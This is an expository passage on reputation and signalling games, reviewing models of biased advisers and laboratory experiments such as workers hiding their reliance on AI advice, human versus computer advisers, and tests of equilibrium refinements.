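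The withheld project would have produced a surplus of about 0.25, where a completed project is worth 1 before costs. She would release the project if the method's practical details survived the interruption. The protection is temporary, but a less able adviser in this example can expect it to last for 500 projects. The result shows that such behaviour is possible in one equilibrium, but does not show that it is common.

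### When does reputation improve decisions?

Reputation works better when the action that impresses the public also helps the public. Wolitzky contrasts the mechanic with a firm in a model by Mailath and Samuelson, where a competent firm can work hard and an inept one cannot. Customers see the quality of past products, and the firm's type occasionally changes. If the firm's cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard. It distinguishes itself from inept firms by doing what customers want, whereas the honest mechanic could distinguish himself only by doing a tune-up on a car that needed a new engine.

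The mechanic's problem would disappear if motorists later learned what each car had needed. Honest and bad mechanics both replace an engine that needs replacing, so a justified replacement would not change anyone's reputation, while an unjustified one would expose a bad mechanic. An honest mechanic could then make the right repair every time without risking their reputation.

Revealing the outcome does not always make advisers report truthfully. The investor in Morris's model learns whether the asset was good, but he cannot tell whether a mistaken adviser was biased or had a misleading signal. If advisers' signals were always right, he could treat any false report as proof of bias, and advisers who cared enough about their reputations would tell the truth. They would also tell the truth if they could later prove what signal they had received. Honest advisers can also report truthfully if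 some biased advisers always say "good" and an equal number always say "bad", because neither report then suggests bias.

Uncertainty about ability can also help. In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) study a client who knows neither how accurate an adviser's information is nor whether she is biased. He can replace her after seeing whether her first recommendation was right. If advisers care enough about keeping their positions, there is an equilibrium in which both biased and unbiased ones report truthfully, because a correct recommendation is evidence of ability. Truthful reporting is not guaranteed, since there may also be an equilibrium in which unbiased advisers always recommend whatever biased ones like least.

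When all advisers tell the truth, this client learns nothing about their bias, because biased and unbiased advisers behave identically. In another equilibrium, which requires weaker career concerns, unbiased advisers tell the truth but biased ones sometimes lie. The lies make his first decision worse, but they also make biased advisers wrong more often, so he replaces more of them. Pavesi and Scotti find that he can be better off with these lies if later decisions matter enough to him and most advisers are well informed.

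## Do people behave as the equilibrium predicts?

Experiments can separately test whether agents give up quality to protect their reputations, whether the public draws correct inferences from what agents do, and whether behaviour settles on the equilibrium that the refinements select. There is good evidence that agents give up quality, but much less that the public infers correctly or that people reach the refined equilibrium.

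### Workers who turned down good advice

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers in the United States to sort 50 blurred images each into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". For each image, workers chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then change their answer. The job paid $10. Workers knew that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay, and that a human-resources specialist's scores would guide the selection. The specialist was told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same task, again with AI assistance.

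For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All workers knew what the specialist would see.

Workers switched their answers on 30.5% of images when their reliance on AI was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% when reliance was private and 76.4% when it was visible. Workers whose reliance was visible took about two seconds longer over their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog calculated that randomly rejecting 14% of the recommendations accepted by the private group would have reduced accuracy by about as much.

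Since the groups differed only in what the evaluator would see, this is direct evidence that people give up quality to protect a reputation, as the less able workers do in Weitzner's model. But reputation explains only part of their reluctance to use AI. Even when nobody was watching, workers rejected 36% of the recommendations that contradicted their own judgment, although no worker was as accurate unaided as the AI.

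Half of the workers whose reliance was visible also learned that the specialist knew of their good track record. Almog expected this reassurance to weaken the effect, but it made no difference. Workers often explained that their track record raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. Similarly, in the consultation example, a less able agent has more to lose by consulting when the prior is high.

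### Were the evaluators right to penalise reliance on AI?

Almog later asked 93 of the returning workers to act as evaluators. Each scored 20 real profiles showing a worker's accuracy and reliance on AI in the first job. A higher score made the evaluator more likely to be matched with that worker, and evaluators earned 25 cents for every correct answer their matched worker gave in the second job. They therefore had no financial reason to care about anything but accuracy.

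An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36, so three more switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 93 evaluators, 69 gave significantly lower scores for reliance, and only one gave significantly higher scores.

In equilibrium, this penalty would have to reflect a correct inference that, among workers who were equally accurate in the first job, those who had relied more on AI would do worse in the second. It is not obvious that they would, because the second job offered the same help. Unaided skill therefore mattered only through its effect on final answers, and the evaluators could already see how accurate those had been in the first job.

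Accuracy on 50 images is an imperfect measure, however, so reliance might add information. A worker who reached 80% with few switches probably recognised many images unaided, which counts in his favour. But a worker who always followed the AI could expect to get 85% right, so a heavy user who scored 80% may just have been unlucky. Data on whether reliance in the first job predicted accuracy in the second would settle the question, but Almog does not report them. The experiment shows that evaluators hold this belief, but not whether it is right.

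We can also ask whether workers responded sensibly to the penalty. By switching less, they gave up 2.7 points of accuracy to reduce their reliance by 4.3 points. At the evaluators' average weights, this would change a score by

−2.7 + 4.3 × 0.36 = −1.2.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that workers lowered their own scores, but they give no sign that hiding their reliance paid off. Workers were right that evaluators penalise reliance but may have overestimated the penalty. (The specialist who scored the first job may also have used different weights.)

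Almog's model takes the evaluator's scoring rule as given. If the AI is right with probability κ and evaluators treat a switch to the AI's answer as equivalent to losing d units of accuracy, a worker should switch when his confidence in his own answer is below κ − d. With κ = 0.85 and d = 0.36, he should keep any answer he is at least 49% sure of. The model explains how workers respond to a penalty, but in an equilibrium the penalty would have to follow from what evaluators infer about a worker who relies on the AI.

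### Why people distrust both steady and changing advice

A laboratory experiment can control exactly how informative an action is. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) ran one with 262 participants at a Japanese university, described in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*. A virtual pot is blue or red with equal probability and keeps its colour throughout the game. The blue pot contains three blue balls and two red ones, and the red pot contains two blue and three red. In each round an adviser draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and gives a guesser the hint "blue" or "red". The guesser then guesses the colour of the pot. Neither learns whether the guesses were right until the end of the game.

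An unbiased adviser earns points when the guess is correct, while a biased one earns points whenever the guess is a particular colour. The two colours are equally likely. Guessers know the probability that the adviser is unbiased, which is 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment.

In equilibrium, an unbiased adviser names the colour she has drawn more often so far, and a biased one always names her favourite. A guesser with no other information should then follow every hint, even if the adviser is probably biased, because a hint is at worst uninformative.

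The prediction changes if the guesser also draws a ball in each round. Suppose half of advisers are unbiased, the first hint is "blue" and the guesser draws a red ball. If advisers behave as just described, the hint is 1.35 times as likely when the pot is blue as when it is red. But a red ball is 1.5 times as likely when the pot is red, so he should guess red. In later rounds, a long run of identical hints should make him suspect bias. If the hint changes, he should conclude that the adviser is unbiased and has seen nearly equal numbers of red and blue balls. In both cases, his own draws may outweigh her hint.

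Guessers who had no draws of their own followed only about 75% of the hints from human advisers who might be biased, when they should have followed all of them. The odds that a guesser followed a hint were 57% lower if it differed from the previous one, and fell by 22% with each repetition. When everyone knew that the adviser was unbiased, guessers still resisted changes but no longer resisted repetition. This supports the idea that repetition makes people suspect bias. Having their own draws had no clear effect on how often guessers followed hints overall, but helped them reject wrong ones.

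The advisers' actual behaviour may justify some of this distrust. In 89.5% of their decisions, unbiased human advisers named the majority colour of the latest three balls, and they gave little weight to earlier draws. Such a hint is right about 65% of the time. Three hints of "blue" followed by one of "red" therefore favour a blue pot by odds of about 3.4 to 1, so a guesser who understood such an adviser would reject her revised hint.

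Rejecting repeated hints cannot be defended in the same way. As Kamijo and colleagues point out, a run of blue hints from an unbiased adviser who judges each draw afresh is good evidence of a blue pot. The same run from a biased adviser is no evidence either way, so a guesser with no other information never gains by guessing red. Rejecting repeated hints was therefore a mistake, but rejecting revised hints may have been a correct inference about advisers who were not playing the equilibrium strategy.

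Guessers' stated beliefs also fit the advisers' real behaviour better than the equilibrium. Each change of hint raised their probability that the adviser was unbiased by about 1.5 percentage points. In equilibrium a single change would prove it, because biased advisers never change their hints. But the biased advisers in the experiment changed theirs 2.9 times in ten rounds on average and the unbiased ones 3.7 times, a difference that could be due to chance. A small adjustment was therefore reasonable. (The question allowed guessers to report a belief at most 20 points from the prior.)

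### Do people trust a computer adviser more?

In some treatments a computer program gave the hints. It followed the equilibrium strategy, except that it named the wrong colour 10% of the time. A regression gives these estimates of how often guessers without draws of their own followed hints:

| Adviser | May be biased | Known to be unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 75% | 83% |
| Program | 81% | 89% |

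The program's overall advantage is 6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, so it could be due to chance. The advantage is clearer among biased advisers, at 15 points with a standard error of 6.7. Guessers penalised a possibly biased program much less than a human for repeating a hint, but almost as much for changing it. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that the program makes the adviser's dilemma less severe, and their data support this for repetition.

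The comparison does not isolate the effect of trust in machines. Guessers were told the program's exact rule, including its error rate, but had to infer a human adviser's strategy. Part of the difference may therefore come from not having to work out the strategy. The games with possibly biased programs also lasted twice as long as those with possibly biased humans.

### Reputation-building in the laboratory

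In the chain-store equilibrium, a weak incumbent protects its reputation early and gives up more often towards the end. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the same reasoning in a lending game. One borrower faces a sequence of lenders over eight rounds. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, −100 if she defaults and 10 for not lending. An ordinary borrower gets 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 without a loan, but there is a small chance that the borrower is a type that prefers to repay.

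Wang (2025), in *Signaling*, a set of lecture slides, gives the predicted and actual rates at which ordinary borrowers repaid. In one group of sessions they were:

| Round | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 68% | 92% |
| 5 | 58% | 85% |
| 6 | 53% | 70% |
| 7 | 40% | 48% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Repayment declines, as the equilibrium predicts, but starts to fall later than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt show that this pattern is rational if lenders believe there is an additional 17% chance that a borrower will prefer to repay. They call this belief a "homemade" prior because participants brought it to the experiment. Participants may plausibly have doubted that everybody would default for money, but an extra parameter also makes the theory easier to fit to the data.

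A change in payoffs provides a harder test. Late in the game, a borrower who randomises must do equally well by defaulting now and by repaying in the hope of another loan. If the next lender lends with probability x, this requires

150 + 10 = 60 + 150x + 10(1 − x),

which gives x = 64%. If defaulting paid 200 instead of 150, x would have to be 74%. Lenders should therefore lend *more* often when borrowers are more tempted to default, which few people would guess.

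Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt and obtained much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicted. Homemade priors could not explain this, and the size of the prior they estimated was inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's estimate.

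In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) studied the chain-store game with one monopolist facing eight entrants in turn. Weak monopolists often fought early entrants, as Kreps and Wilson's model predicts. But they also fought when the experiment included no strong monopolists, although Selten's argument implies that nobody should fight in that case. Homemade priors, the beliefs about types that subjects bring to the experiment, might explain this, but Jung and colleagues also found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) add that the experiment gave monopolists so few options that its results may not carry over to real markets.

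Potters and van Winden tested a one-shot lobbying game in 1996 that shows the same difficulty with randomisation. A lobbyist with a good or a bad case can pay to send a message to a politician. In the refined equilibrium, all lobbyists with a good case pay, and just enough of those with a bad case pay to keep the politician indifferent. The share of bad-case lobbyists who pay should not depend on the cost of the message. According to Wang, the predicted share was 25% in two of the treatments, but 38% paid when the message cost a quarter of what they stood to gain, and 16% when it cost three quarters.

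This failure matters less in the consultation example, because there the theory predicts that the less able agents' own gain from consulting affects how many of them consult.

### Which equilibrium do people reach?

Brandts and Holt designed a 1992 experiment, also in Wang's slides, to test the intuitive criterion. In it, two thirds of workers are able. Each worker chooses whether to invest in education, and an employer then assigns her to a challenging or a dull job. Every worker prefers the challenging job, and the employer wants to give it only to able workers. If the job assignment didn't matter, able workers would prefer to invest and less able ones would prefer not to.

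There is one equilibrium in which everybody invests and another in which nobody does, because employers would take investment as a sign of low ability and assign the dull job. The second equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion because only an able worker could have a reason to invest. A less able worker gets 140 in that equilibrium and could get at most 100 by investing.

Able workers invested in every round. The share of less able workers who invested rose from 25% in the first four rounds to 75% in the last four, so play moved towards the equilibrium that passes the test. But in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria, and found that play could instead move towards the less refined equilibrium. Wang attributes this to early rounds in which less able workers happened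 to choose the unusual action more often, so employers learned to distrust it.

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, compared refinements in a series of games with two equilibria, only one of which passed the stricter test. Participants played each game at least ten times with changing partners. Some of the results for rounds six to ten were:

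| Stricter test | Passes the stricter test | Passes only the weaker test | Neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divine equilibrium | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universally divine equilibrium | 37% | 32% | 31% |

Universal divinity is close to D1, so this is poor support for using D1 to choose between equilibria. The intuitive criterion also succeeded only in particular games. Both equilibria in the third row pass it, yet together they account for only 53% of outcomes. Most departures came from the senders. All the equilibria in the table are pooling, but the two types often sent different messages, each tending to choose the message from the equilibrium it preferred.

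The reasoning behind a refinement may also need to be obvious before people follow it. In an experiment by Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), a monopolist with high or low costs chooses an output from 1 to 7, and a potential rival sees the output but not the costs. A high-cost firm can always do better than by producing 6 or 7, so a low-cost firm can reveal itself by producing 6. Wang's slides report how often experienced low-cost players did so in the last 12 rounds:

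| What happens if a high-cost firm produces 6 or 7 | Low-cost firms that produce 6 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid it | 88% |
| It makes a loss | 80% |
| It makes a small profit, but less than it could make otherwise | 0% |

A fully rational rival would draw the same inference in all three cases.

People may also avoid the equilibrium a refinement selects if it would make them worse off. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports that the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicts behavior poorly when another sequential equilibrium is better for everyone. The Spence example with 99% productive workers has such an equilibrium.

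*Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) compares a game in which the receiver sees the signal exactly with one in which chance disturbs it. The noisy game has a unique equilibrium, so there is less need for refinements. The amount of signalling in that equilibrium depends on the prior, and the paper's laboratory data support the theory.

### Models that fit better

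One alternative keeps correct beliefs but lets people make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose better actions more often but not always, and everyone's beliefs allow for this. Suppose that in the consultation example an advantage of one unit makes an action e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. If λ = 4 and all able agents work alone, the share c of less able agents who consult solves

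c/(1 − c) = exp[3 − 4/(2 − c)],

which gives c ≈ 56% instead of 67%. The evaluator still infers correctly from the agents' actual behaviour, so this too is a fixed point. Mistakes of this kind can also explain why fewer lobbyists with bad cases send a message when it costs them more.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt drop the requirement of correct beliefs for games that people play only once. For each of their games, they find one set of payoffs at which behaviour matches the equilibrium closely and another at which it departs widely. They attribute the departures to differences in payoffs combined with "noisy introspection", or imprecise reasoning about what others will do. Level-k models also drop the requirement, by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. Neither approach is a safe replacement for equilibrium in signalling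 games. Banks and colleagues tried several simple decision rules for senders, such as treating all responses as equally likely, and none explained the departures from equilibrium well.

Learning models do better when people play repeatedly. In the lobbying experiment, lobbyists paid for a message 46% of the time when politicians' past responses made it profitable and 28% when they did not. Politicians granted the request 77% of the time when past experience favoured doing so and 37% otherwise. Anderson and Camerer (2000), whose results Wang also reports, estimated how much weight players in a signalling game give to the payoffs they would have received from actions they did not choose. The weight was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means players ignore these payoffs and 1 means they learn as much from them as from the payoffs they actually received.

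Learning can bring the public's conjecture close to the truth for actions that people take often. For an action that hardly anyone takes, the public's belief may still reflect a few early accidents, which helps explain why groups can settle into different equilibria depending on how they began.
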